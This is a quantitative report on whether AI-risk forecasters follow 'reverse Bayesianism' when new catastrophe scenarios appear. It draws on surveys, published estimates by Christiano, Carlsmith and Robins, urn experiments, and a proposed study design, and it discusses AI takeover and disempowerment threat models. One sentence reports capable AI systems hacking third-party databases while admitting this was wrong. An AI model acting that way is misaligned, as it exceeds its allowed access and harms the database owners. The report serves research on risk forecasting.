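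The test has a further problem even for those who had read it. The question covers every route by which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so Christiano's scenarios were a refinement for anyone who took it literally. The rule predicts a flat median for these respondents, but after rounding it also predicts one for respondents who treated the scenario as an expansion and gave it 2%.

### The rise in December 2024

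The move from 5% to 10% is less different from a flat line than it looks. Portfolio gives 1,489 answers across all three versions of the question in December 2024, and 51% of them were 10% or higher. If about two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead of at or above it, the median would have been below 10%. Many people choose 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers.

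The mean is a better guide to the size of the change, and it rose by 2.1 points for the main wording. If every respondent had recognized one new scenario and given it the same credence, that credence would have to be 2.1% under addition or about 2.5% under proportional rescaling, and neither figure is implausible.

Ordinary learning could just as easily produce the same rise. A forecaster who puts the risk at 16.2% will move to 18.3% after hearing news that is only 1.16 times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if none is. There was plenty of news in 2024, and the researchers seem to have responded to it, because the expected date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2047 to 2042 between the two surveys.

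The best-known new scenarios also came too late to explain the rise between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups* both came out in 2025, after AI Impacts had collected its answers. Some respondents may have known forerunners of these ideas, but no widely cited statement of a new scenario appeared between the two surveys. AI Impacts has not yet published a survey that could reflect either of the 2025 scenarios.

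AI Impacts asks about named dangers, but not in a form the test can use. Respondents say how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals. These are percentages of respondents, not probabilities. A person may be very concerned about deepfakes because she thinks they are certain to spread, and equally concerned about AI with badly set goals because the result would be terrible, even if she gives it only a 5% chance. The developments can also all happen together, so they don't form a partition, and there are no ratios for the rule to preserve.

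Each round of the series also reaches different people. AI Impacts invites recent authors, and Grace and colleagues widened the pool from two publication venues to six in 2023, although they found no notable effect on opinion. In December 2024 only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in those venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It put a version of the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Part of that gap comes from slightly different wording, answer options in ranges, and the more than two years between the surveys, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event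 about AI risk.

### The 2026 summit and its priorities

People who work on existential risk give higher totals than typical AI researchers, which should make their estimates more useful for the test. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

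The question does not mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause. Respondents also disagreed about what the question covered. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance of happening and might not be bad. Respondents who disagree this much would also disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a catastrophe or part of "no AI catastrophe".

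Even if the figure did measure AI risk, a comparison of group averages would miss the difference between proportional rescaling and addition. A person who puts the risk at 25% and then recognizes a new scenario with a 10% probability would move to 32.5% under proportional rescaling and 35% under addition, a gap of 2.5 points. The summit answers had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the mean of 59 of them has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than the gap. The gap would be visible only in one person's answers at two different times.

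The organizers also asked about separate scenarios, but only about how much effort each deserves. Attendees rated whether the community should, on the current margin, put more or fewer resources into each danger, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, which includes permanent authoritarian rule, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more". Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected AI to be able to automate nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and the negative average came almost entirely from those who expected this later.

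These surveys could easily be read as evidence of displacement, with probability shifting from misaligned AI to coups. In 2020 the median specialist gave half of the probability of an AI catastrophe to the three scenarios involving misaligned systems. Six years later, a similar community wanted slightly less work on misaligned takeover and much more on takeover by people, the scenario that Forethought's report had popularized in the meantime.

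Priorities and credences can change independently, though. Suppose an attendee has always given 15% to misaligned takeover and 5% to human takeover, and she believes the field devotes 90% of its effort to the first and 10% to the second. If she thinks effort should be proportional to probability, she will want a 75/25 split. She will then answer "less" for misaligned takeover and "more" for human takeover, although she considers misaligned takeover three times as probable and has never changed either estimate.

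Several attendees explained their answers in these terms, giving reasons that do not concern how probable the danger is. One considered all the dangers extremely important and answered according to which were most neglected. Another wanted less of the community's effort to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it but unlikely to deal with authoritarian risks in the same way. A third favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

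The way the question was worded may have pushed some answers below zero. A critic of the survey pointed out that attendees could understand the question in two ways. Some probably thought everything deserved more resources and voted accordingly. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so they had to mark something down to mark anything up. If they chose "less" for misaligned takeover, they may only have meant that it currently gets the most.

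The same critic thought that the organizers had partly created the result by inviting people who already shared a set of ideas and by putting prominent memos in favour of work on human takeover on the reading list. He said they then polled the attendees and presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. One organizer acknowledged that the agenda had included talks on human takeover, that some popular memos had emphasized it, and that some attendees had filled in the survey after reading them. But soon after the memos went online, the organizers had ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos on risks from AI that does what its users want had received many votes, while some that the organizers had initially highlighted received fewer. The organizer also thought that many people had probably answered the survey before engaging with the memos, but did not have full data.

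Neither side settled how large the effect was. The organizers could estimate it roughly by comparing answers given before the memos went online with those given afterwards, although they could detect only a large difference with two small groups drawn from 59 people. Most attendees had probably known about human takeover for months, since Forethought's report was almost a year old. Another memo could have made the scenario more vivid or given them new arguments, but it would rarely have introduced them to the idea.

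## Applying the test to individual forecasters

When one person makes estimates on two dates, any difference between the estimates can't come from a change in respondents. This section examines three public records of this kind, from Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and a mathematics student who posts his reasoning online. None clearly passes or fails the test. Calculations without a cited source are original to this report.

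### Paul Christiano

In April 2023 Christiano posted a list of probabilities because people had misread numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Four entries make up that total. He had discussed related dangers in an interview in December 2021.

| Entry, April 2023 | Credence (%) | What it covers | December 2021 |
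|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI that humans build | 15 | Anything before human mental work is basically obsolete | "Failure to align AI": an expected loss of 10–20% |
| Later takeover | 7 | The first systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | No separate number |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9 | For example, a more destructive war or terrorism | War discussed, no number |
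| Other irreversible mistakes | 15 | For example, a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people "driving ourselves crazy" | Bad collective decisions discussed, no number |

The 2021 figure comes from Christiano's conversation with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Christiano guessed that failing to align AI (getting it to try to do what people want) makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He confirmed that the estimate already allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds.

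The 2021 figure is not directly comparable with 46%, although the estimate appears to have more than doubled in sixteen months. The 2021 figure covers only alignment failures, and it is an expected loss, meaning the probability of a failure multiplied by the fraction of the future's value that the failure destroys. For example, a 20% chance of losing half of that value is an expected loss of 10%. Christiano told Filan that the worst possible failure would destroy close to 100% of the future's value, but he gave no average for milder failures.

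The closest 2023 match to his 2021 estimate is the 22% for takeover of either kind. The 2021 estimate, an expected loss of 10% to 20%, fits a 22% chance of takeover if the average takeover destroys between 45% and 91% of the future's value. That range is believable for someone who thought in 2023 that a takeover might not be objectively terrible, and that AI systems might care about humans just enough to let them live. So his estimate of takeover may not have changed. The match could also be the 15% alone, but then the top of the 2021 range doesn't fit, because the average takeover would have to destroy more than 100% of the future's value.

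Christiano's other numbers from the same spring are just as easy to mismatch. According to Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, he told the podcast Bankless that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The matching figure on his list is the 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, not the 22% or the 46%. In the discussion under the list, he also gave a 50% chance of takeover if nobody made any effort to avoid it. Somebody who collected his "AI takeover" figures without the definitions would have 10–20%, 22% and 50%, even though he had not changed his mind.

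Whether the test applies depends on when he recognized the dangers that make up the other 24 points, and he had recognized them by December 2021. He told Filan that AI would speed everything up, so that a destructive nuclear war that might once have taken centuries to arrive could come within a couple of years. Apart from alignment, the risk that scared him most was that people would go astray in working out what they value while machines did much of the thinking. They would be happy with the result, and nobody outside the process would be left to object. These are recognizably the dangers behind the 9% and the second 15% in his 2023 estimates. He attached no probability to either in 2021, but his awareness of them did not grow between the two dates.

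One can still ask where the 24 points would have come from if the scenarios they cover had been new to him at some earlier time and he had learned nothing else since. For each possible source, working backwards from the 2023 list gives the takeover estimate he should have held before.

| Source of the 24 points | Takeover before (%) | No catastrophe before (%) | Average loss per takeover that fits the 2021 figure |
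|---|---|---|---|
| "No AI catastrophe" (addition) | 22 | 78 | 45–91% |
| Both old entries in proportion (proportional rescaling) | 28.9 | 71.1 | 35–69% |
| Takeover (displacement) | 46 | 54 | 22–43% |

When takeover is the only old danger, rescaling within AI catastrophe gives the same numbers as displacement. Drawing from the residual gives 22% for takeover, the same as addition, with another 24% in the residual.

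The last row fits least well with what he told Filan, because it requires the average takeover to destroy less than half of the future's value while the worst would destroy nearly all of it. The other two rows are both plausible, and his numbers are too imprecise to distinguish them. He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat the figures as having half a significant figure. Going from 33% to 66% changes the log odds by about 1.4, whereas the results of addition and proportional rescaling differ by only 0.37 here.

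Christiano's record is therefore inconclusive, because it lacks his probability of takeover from before he took the other dangers seriously. If his definitions and the rest of his outlook had stayed the same, a figure near 29% would have favoured proportional rescaling, and one near 22% addition or a residual draw.

His 2023 list could serve as the "before" list in a later test, though probably not for gradual disempowerment. When Filan asked him in 2021 what failure would look like, he already described, as his default picture, a world that slowly drifts off the rails, in which people resemble a rich man whose instructions never quite lead to anything. AI-enabled coups are a better candidate, but his entry for other irreversible mistakes mixes a few named examples with whatever he had not thought of. The probability of coups could therefore have come from that entry or from "no AI catastrophe".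 A researcher who replied to him was more explicit, keeping 33% for outcomes that fit none of his own categories, next to 31% for doom and 36% for things going fine. That kind of entry can make room for both new dangers and new ways in which things turn out well.

### Joe Carlsmith

In April 2021, Carlsmith released a draft report, part of a project at the funder Open Philanthropy, about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. In May 2022 he added a note that his risk estimate had gone up. His definition and deadline had stayed the same, but he had not recognized a new scenario.

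| Date | Estimate | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking AI, in scenarios where six premises all hold |
| April 2021 | About 6–7% | The same, plus power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises |
| May 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 |

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of his probabilities for six premises, rounded from 5.1%. He gave 65% to people being able to build sufficiently powerful, goal-directed systems by 2070, 80% to there being strong incentives to build them, and 40% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He gave 65% to some of the misaligned systems seeking power in harmful ways, 40% to this growing until humanity as a whole is disempowered, and 95% to the result being an existential catastrophe.

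The May 2022 note gives the new total but no new values for the premises and no explanation of the change. If Carlsmith had become certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 and had changed nothing else, the product would have risen to only 7.9%, so expecting powerful AI sooner cannot account for the whole increase. He must have raised his probability for another premise or given more weight to catastrophes in which a premise fails.

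Only the second of these could include awareness growth. In 2021 he named two scenarios outside the premises: somebody deploys a misaligned system by accident, or somebody builds one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought scenarios outside the premises added a percentage point or two, and he didn't think the two he had named made up more than about half the risk. If they had made up half, they would have raised his estimate from 5% to 10%, so in principle they could explain most of the rise. But he already had both in mind, so giving them more weight would mean reassessing known dangers rather than becoming aware of new ones.

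Carlsmith's critics had given him a reason to reconsider his estimate. One objected that splitting a claim into many steps tends to lower the estimated probability, because each step looks a little doubtful and the conclusion can be true even when a step fails. Carlsmith responded by adding an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises. He also called his estimate highly unstable and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. His move from 5% to over 10% is well within that range.

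None of the five explanations can produce this record, because none of them raises an old entry, and here one at least doubled. The forecaster must therefore have learned something or corrected an earlier mistake. If the forecaster learned something, the evidence was at least 2.1 times as probable given that the catastrophe is coming as given that it is not. That is a change of about 0.75 in log odds over thirteen months, for one careful person and one unchanged scenario. In the first worked example, addition moved the log odds of the old dangers by 0.048.

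Carlsmith's record cannot test reverse Bayesianism, because the rule applies only when a forecaster recognizes a new danger, and his record contains none. A test would require an estimate for a danger he first recognized after April 2021, along with 2021 and 2022 estimates for two older dangers. Estimates for a second older danger would have been useful even without a new one. If he had put the risk from misuse at 2% in 2021 and 4% in 2022, the rise in his power-seeking estimate would look like growing worry about AI in general, whereas an unchanged 2% would suggest that the rise was specific to power-seeking systems.

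### A headline that rose from 3.38% to 17.42%

The third record is the most detailed. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, took eleven claims from Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*. Each claim, if true, is a reason to expect that AI will not doom humanity. One example is that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks) isn't coming by 2040. Robins gave a probability to nearly all of the claims, merged two, and combined the results in a flowchart. He called the outcome his baseline, and later his "inside view". He then reduced it by three factors to account for outside considerations: past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) thought the risk was tiny, and AI developers and top officials did not seem worried.

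| Date | Inside view (%) | Adjustment | Headline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.63 | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 2.76 |
| By 23 June 2025 | 37.5 | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 3.38 |
| A few weeks later, in a debate | 38 | × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 | About 8 |
| 6 August 2026 | 42.22 | 60% weight on superforecasters, at 0.88% | 17.42 |

A paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned AI agents prompted the first change, leading him to lower his probability that AI will be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. The second came when Shapira pressed him on the three factors in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He weakened all three on the spot, for instance after hearing that a former director at the US National Security Council had endorsed a book warning of extinction. The 2026 post compares the new headline estimate with 3.38% and leaves out the 8%.

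Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gave two causes for the increase. He revised his probabilities for some of the old claims and, much more importantly in his view, decided that the three factors had been a mistake. He dropped the factor about failed predictions, partly because nobody could be around to observe a past extinction. He also dropped the one about insiders, calling his earlier trust in them naive and noting that developers had since become much more vocal about the risk. He kept the superforecasters but lowered their weight from 80% to 60% because they had badly underestimated AI progress. For example, they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

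Only three of the claims changed. The probabilities he listed reproduce his inside view for both years if we assume that a harmless, moral or aligned AI always leads on to the ninth claim, "Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace". Under that assumption, we can calculate how much each revision alone would have changed the starting estimate of 37.5%.

| Claim | June 2025 (%) | August 2026 (%) | Inside view if only this claim had changed (%) |
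|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15 | 5 | 42.0 |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30 | 15 | 42.0 |
| Humans would identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20 | 30 | 34.1 |
| All three | – | – | 42.2 |

The reasons he gave are ordinary evidence about claims already on the list. Progress in AI had continued. Capable systems had hacked into third-party databases while admitting that this was wrong. Companies and governments had responded to a run of alarming but non-catastrophic incidents, which made him more hopeful about the third claim. However, he told Shapira in 2025 that somebody could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15% on moral goodness, so part of that revision may come from the debate and not from the year's events.

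His figures allow a test of reverse Bayesianism because the flowchart contains two routes to doom. Either an unaligned AI takes over, or humanity is doomed even though the AI is harmless or aligned.

| Inside view (%) | June 2025 | August 2026 | Change in log ratio to "no doom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom from unaligned AI | 27.7 | 32.9 | +0.25 |
| Doom despite harmless or aligned AI | 9.8 | 9.3 | +0.02 |
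| No doom | 62.5 | 57.8 | – |

Unaligned AI went from 2.8 to 3.5 times as probable as the other route. Making room for a new danger would not produce this pattern, in which one old danger gained about 5 points while everything else lost a little. The changed ratio does not count against reverse Bayesianism, because he added no new route to doom. If he had changed only his view on when AGI will arrive, the probabilities of both routes would have risen by 0.18 on the log scale, which would have looked as if he had added a new route.

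The headline figures are even more misleading, because nearly all of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% comes from the change of method. Applying the 2025 factors to the 2026 inside view gives 3.8%, and applying the 2026 weighting to the 2025 inside view gives 15.5%. The new method therefore accounts for 12.2 to 13.6 of the 14 points, depending on whether the method or the inside view changes first. Anyone who saw only the headline figures and knew that he had read about new scenarios might infer that he had given those scenarios about 14%, or 14.5% under proportional rescaling.

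His published figure also responds weakly to new dangers. In June 2025, adding a new scenario at 4% to his inside view would have raised the published figure only from 3.38% to 3.74%. Under the 2026 weighting, it would have added 1.6 percentage points. The weighting also combines forecasts of different events. The 0.88% is the superforecasters' median for an event by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, while his published 2025 figure was for the doom of humanity by 2040.

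He had considered some recently named scenarios before the first post. Under the claim about peace, he wrote of gradual disempowerment, "This seems…fine to me", because as a utilitarian he cares about wellbeing and not about who is in control. He worried somewhat about a dictatorship made permanent by technology, and he called war between rival superintelligent systems too speculative to comment on. The probability of all three was already included in the 80% for peace or the 20% against it.

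One item in the 2026 post does resemble awareness growth. He wrote that he was quite worried about "o-risks", in which humanity locks in a future that is pleasant but far worse than it could have been. The 2025 post does not mention them. O-risks are a subset of the futures he counts as peaceful, so if the idea was new to him, it was a refinement. In that case reverse Bayesianism requires the 80% to stay the same, and it did. This is weak support, because he gave no probability for o-risks, may have known of them earlier, and also left five other claims unchanged.

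Robins's published numbers are not detailed enough to show whether he followed reverse Bayesianism, but his reasons for the increase are fairly clear, since old claims and a new method together explain all of it. Testing the rule would require knowing how he divided the 20% among the dangers that remain with an aligned AI, in both years. Any danger he first recognized after June 2025 could then be compared with those he had already recognized.

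### People who publish their estimates

These three forecasters are atypical. Christiano described two of the best-known scenarios himself, Carlsmith spent months on a report about one danger, and Robins went through Shapira's list in public and encouraged readers to write up their own numbers. People who think this much about AI risk tend to have encountered most scenarios early, so there are few moments when their awareness could grow.

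Forecasters also choose when to publish. Someone whose estimates have moved has a reason to write a second post, while someone who rescaled everything by 4% has little to announce. Public records may therefore overrepresent large revisions and changes of method. A published estimate may also be lower than the forecaster's actual credence. One critic of Carlsmith's report argued that people in his community had tended to publish low estimates of AI risk to avoid sounding alarmist. Carlsmith replied that he had tried not to err in either direction. If the critic is right about others, some increases in published estimates come from a greater willingness to publish high numbers.

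The opposite kind of person appears in the comments under Robins's 2025 post. Peter Wildeford wrote there that he gave 20–30% to doom but less than 5% to literal extinction, because doom includes futures in which people lose power and may even live pleasantly. This astonished another commenter, who had assumed that any loss of control would end in extinction and called that assumption naive in retrospect. His awareness seems to have grown during the exchange, but he gave no estimate of his own before or after it.

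## Designing a test that follows the same people

The commenter who had assumed that any loss of control would end in extinction could have supplied the missing evidence if somebody had asked him for a full list of credences before and after the exchange. Economists can do this in a laboratory because they decide when something new appears and can question everybody before and after it does. Their experiments use urns, which make the rule easier to follow than a list of catastrophes does, but the experiments also show what a study of AI risk estimates would need. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

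### Balls with a new prize

A 2022 working paper, an early version of *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, reports two urn experiments by Christoph Becker, Tigran Melkonyan, Eugenio Proto, Andis Sofianos and Stefan Trautmann. In the prize experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched an assistant draw 20 balls from an urn, returning each one before the next draw. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190 tokens, but the students knew only what they saw drawn. Each then estimated the probability of drawing each prize.

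Next the experimenters brought out a second urn, drew one ball from it to reveal a prize nobody had seen, and tipped its 15 balls into the original urn without saying how many there were. The students then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes. The new prize was worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. The experimenters told some students that the original urn held "two and only two prizes" and gave no hint of a change, while they told others that new balls might arrive at any point.

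Adding new balls removed none of the old ones, so there were still two 80s for every three 190s. A student who knew the contents would have lowered their estimates from 40% to 32% for the 80s and from 60% to 48% for the 190s, leaving 20% for the new prize. The students made room for the new prize by lowering their average estimates by 8 to 10 points for the 80s and by 11 to 14 points for the 190s, depending on the session. The table shows how the ratio between the two estimates compared before and after.

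| Session | 95% interval for the average change in the ratio | Bayes factor | Students who kept the ratio exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, low new prize | −0.06 to 0.05 | 14.8 | 23 of 75 |
| No warning, high new prize | −0.06 to 0.14 | 6.6 | 12 of 75 |
| Warning, low new prize | −0.06 to 0.03 | 9.7 | 23 of 93 |
| Warning, high new prize | −0.04 to 0.05 | 16.4 | 10 of 100 |

The Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit "no average change" than "some average change", and Becker and colleagues treat values above 3 as strong evidence for the rule. All four Bayes factors are above 3, and all four intervals include zero. A student who took the whole 20 points from the 190s would have moved the ratio from 0.67 to 1, so the averages clearly rule out displacement as the general habit. The evidence is weaker against another simple mistake, taking 10 points from each old prize, which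 would move the ratio from 0.67 to 0.60. Three of the intervals narrowly exclude a change of that size, and the widest includes it.

The sessions with a warning and a high new prize have the highest Bayes factor for no change, yet they are the only ones where a second test, which considers both the direction and size of each student's change, rejected the rule (p = 0.043 after correction for running four tests). In those sessions, 61 students moved the ratio one way and 29 the other. Becker and colleagues attribute the conflict to a large number of very small shifts in the same direction. The Bayes factor is also poor at detecting small shifts, because the alternative they chose puts half its weight on average changes larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, so a small but consistent shift fits "no change" better than it fits the alternative.

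Only 68 of the 343 students in the comparison, about a fifth, kept the ratio exactly. Six of them had not changed any estimate, so the other 62 had reduced their estimates proportionally, whether deliberately or not. The narrow confidence intervals describe the average, not the spread of individuals, so they do not support Becker and colleagues' claim that 95% of participants deviated very little. Their histograms do show most changes close to zero, with a few much larger. Nobody knows how many of the other 275 students departed from the rule and how many were just imprecise, because the experimenters never asked anyone to estimate the same urn twice with nothing added in between.

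The students gave almost no credence to prizes they had not seen. The experimenters did not ask for this credence directly, but they let the estimates add up to less than 100%, and the remainder can be treated as a residual. Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 students gave estimates that added up to exactly 100%, including 182 of the 193 who had heard that new balls might arrive. After the surprise, the remainder was reliably above zero only for students who had both heard the warning and seen a low prize. Most students therefore had no residual, so the experiment could not show whether they would have used one. Some may have left nothing over only because people expect percentages to add up to 100.

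### Marbles of a new colour

For their marble experiment, Becker and colleagues recruited 174 people at the University of Warwick, fewer than the planned 300 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person drew 30 marbles, one at a time and with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. Every urn contained 100 marbles in two to four colours, and some colours had only 12 marbles. After every draw, the person estimated how many marbles there were of each colour seen so far and entered the residual, the number of marbles in colours not yet seen, in a separate field.

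The test compared the ratios between known colours just before and just after a new colour appeared. None of nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, though two would have without it. The Bayes factors ranged from 1.6 to 9.5, with two below 3. In a 2023 presentation by Becker and colleagues, the evidence looks weaker for the fourth colour's appearance in the first urn, when people had three old colours to keep in proportion. Pooling the three ratios gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 and an interval of −0.64 to −0.03 for the average change. The same comparison for the last urn gives a Bayes factor of 5.6, so the weaker result may be due to chance.

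Across the nine comparisons, 498 of 1,169 ratios (about 43%) stayed exactly the same. In 320 of those cases the person had left every old estimate unchanged, perhaps because a button on the screen filled in the previous number. If the person's estimates still added up to 100, the new colour's share had come entirely from the "not yet seen" field. This residual draw passes the test because the test covers only colours already on the list.

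In all nine comparisons, more of the ratios that changed fell than rose, by 377 to 294 in total. The experimenters always put the colour that a person had thought more common in the numerator. Errors in her first estimates exaggerated, on average, the gap between the colours she had called common and rare, so the gap would tend to shrink on any second answer, even with no new colour. The pull towards equal shares would have the same effect. Neither comes from awareness growth, and measuring them requires a group that answers twice without seeing a new colour.

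The explicit field also produced a very different residual. About a third of the participants still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws, which is closer to the answers of the AI safety specialists of 2020, who gave 20% to "other". Each new colour lowered the residual by about 8 points, and each further draw lowered it by about 0.7. People apparently thought each discovery left less to discover, although the unpacking effect kept the residual too high when the last colours appeared.

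### When the urn itself may change

In *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, Becker (2023) notes that the prediction of reverse Bayesianism "is indistinguishable from a null result". Participants can leave the ratios unchanged whether they reason carefully or pay no attention. The follow-up therefore created a situation in which the ratios should change.

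Its 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns. They knew that the contents might change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. Half of them also knew that any new contents would consist of five colours in equal numbers. Anyone in that half who concluded that the contents had changed should have put the chance of drawing each colour at 20%, whatever the ratios between their earlier estimates.

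This appears to be the experiment behind the regime-change finding in the version that the *Journal of the European Economic Association* put online in November 2025. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* does not report in its abstract how many participants discarded their old model or after how many draws. Becker and colleagues write that the change came "eventually", and the delay matters for AI forecasters. A person who reads about a new danger may repeat her old ratios that afternoon but rebuild her whole view over the next few months. A study that ended that afternoon would record her as a reverse Bayesian.

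### Why urns flatter the rule

The prize experiment guaranteed the rule's main premise. Students watched balls go in and saw none come out, so the new prize gave them no reason to favour one old prize over the other. A new AI scenario can give a reason to favour one old scenario over another, as the example of the coup plotter's accomplices showed. It can also be unclear whether an old entry already covered the new scenario. "Takeover" may or may not have included coups, whereas a ball worth 375 tokens was plainly not one of the 80-token balls.

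The students' arithmetic was also easier, because they had only one simple ratio to keep, 40 to 60 between the two old prizes. A forecaster with entries for takeover, misuse, "other" and "no AI catastrophe" has six ratios to maintain, some of them between an entry of 2% and one of 85%. Weeks may pass between her two answers, and she will have seen the news in the meantime, while the students had only the second urn to think about.

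The experimenters also paid participants in a way that rewarded honest answers, using a method Edi Karni proposed in 2009. A participant states her probability of winning a prize by drawing from the urn, and the computer draws a random probability. If hers is higher, she plays for the prize with a draw from the urn, and if it is lower, she plays for it at the computer's odds. Misstating her probability can't get her a better gamble and may get her a worse one, so she does best by being honest. This method can't be used for human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the prize.

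The unknown in the prize experiment also consisted of more money. Students who had heard the warning asked a higher price for the right to draw from the original urn, on average 138 tokens against 110 in the low-prize sessions, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the students viewed the unknown with hope rather than fear. They caution that selling prices tend to be high for uncertain gambles anyway. In any case, an unknown route to catastrophe gives people little reason for hope. Becker and colleagues also acknowledge that their surprises were easy to fit into people's existing beliefs, and suggest testing more complex events next.

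### What to ask, and what to record first

An AI study can use the same basic design as the urn experiments, in which each person gives estimates, encounters something new and gives estimates again. The form should ask for the unconditional probability of each scenario, not its probability given a catastrophe. The conditional probabilities could look the same whether people scaled down their old estimates proportionally or added the new scenario's risk on top of them. The form should also fix a date (say, by 2100) and define catastrophe broadly enough to include a permanent loss of human control in which people survive, since gradual disempowerment would otherwise hardly count.

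Four entries are enough for the first list:

- takeover by AI systems, excluding any seizure of power by people;
- misuse of AI by people to cause mass death;
- any other AI catastrophe, including routes the respondent has not thought of;
- no AI catastrophe.

The third entry, "other", covers unknown routes by definition, so it already included gradual disempowerment and the analyst doesn't have to guess afterwards where that scenario belonged. On a strict reading of the rule, the probability of gradual disempowerment should then come out of "other", while Karni and Vierø's later model lets "other" change freely. Both require takeover, misuse and "no AI catastrophe" to keep their ratios to one another, so the main test uses those three entries, and the analyst reports "other" separately.

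Respondents could estimate how many futures out of 1,000 would include each outcome. This lets them answer to a tenth of a percentage point, and Tversky and Koehler also found that using frequencies reduced the unpacking effect. Some people will still write 50 or 100, though they won't have to.

Recording who already knew the scenario is harder, because asking "have you heard of gradual disempowerment?" makes the person aware of it. Instead, right after the first list, the study should ask everyone to write down every way they can think of that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two coders who don't know which group each person will join can then mark whether the new scenario appears. People who know a scenario may forget to write it down, so the last page of the study should also ask whether they had come across it before. That page should include a made-up scenario to identify people who claim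 to recognize everything.

People write the open list before the study assigns them to groups, so an analyst can drop everyone who mentioned the scenario and still have comparable groups. The recognition question comes after some groups have read about the scenario, and people often feel that they knew something all along once they have heard it. Dropping respondents based on their answers to that question could make the groups differ. The answers are better used to estimate how many people already knew of the scenario but left it off the open list.

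### Four groups

About two weeks after the first list, the study randomly assigns people to four groups. The wait is needed because within a single sitting people would remember their numbers and might repeat them to be consistent, which would look like addition or a residual draw. A year would be too long because they would have learned too much in the meantime. The form should not display or fill in the earlier answers, because of the effect the button seems to have had in the marble experiment.

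| Group | Reads a description of the scenario | Second form names the scenario | What can move its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | News, second thoughts and carelessness |
| Description | Yes | No | The same, plus awareness of the scenario |
| Name | No | Yes | The same as the control group, plus a longer list |
| Full | Yes | Yes | All of these |

People in the control and name groups read a text of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as how meteorologists score their forecasts. The scenario description should cover who does what and how it ends, and leave out endorsements, references to recent incidents and arguments that the scenario is likely. It will still provide some evidence, because coherence alone can make a story persuasive. But it should provide much less than *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues its case for many pages.

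People in the name group see only the words "gradual disempowerment", so their answers show the effect of the form alone. If they lower their other estimates as much as people in the full group do, the study has measured a questionnaire effect. The phrase conveys little to someone who has never heard it, so the form needs a box for "I don't know what this means".

The description group answers the old form, where the new scenario has to go under "other". Because the wording doesn't change, this group's second list comes closest to showing the effect of awareness growth alone. Afterwards, each person says how many of the futures in each entry involve the new scenario, which gives her credence in it. People who make a residual draw will give the same list as before, so a group of them would look like the control group.

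Before giving the second list, everyone says whether they still consider their earlier estimates a reasonable starting point. Pettigrew allows people to say no, and the analyst can examine those people separately. If the control group says no as often as the full group, the new scenario was not the reason. Everyone gives a third list three months later to catch people who take longer to change their minds.

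### Analysing the lists

Suppose a respondent first estimates total AI risk at 25% and gives the new scenario 5%. The table shows what she would answer on the full form under three of the explanations.

| Credence (%) | First list | Proportional rescaling | Addition | Residual draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 12 | 11.4 | 12 | 12 |
| Misuse | 5 | 4.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 8 | 7.6 | 8 | 3 |
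| New scenario | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
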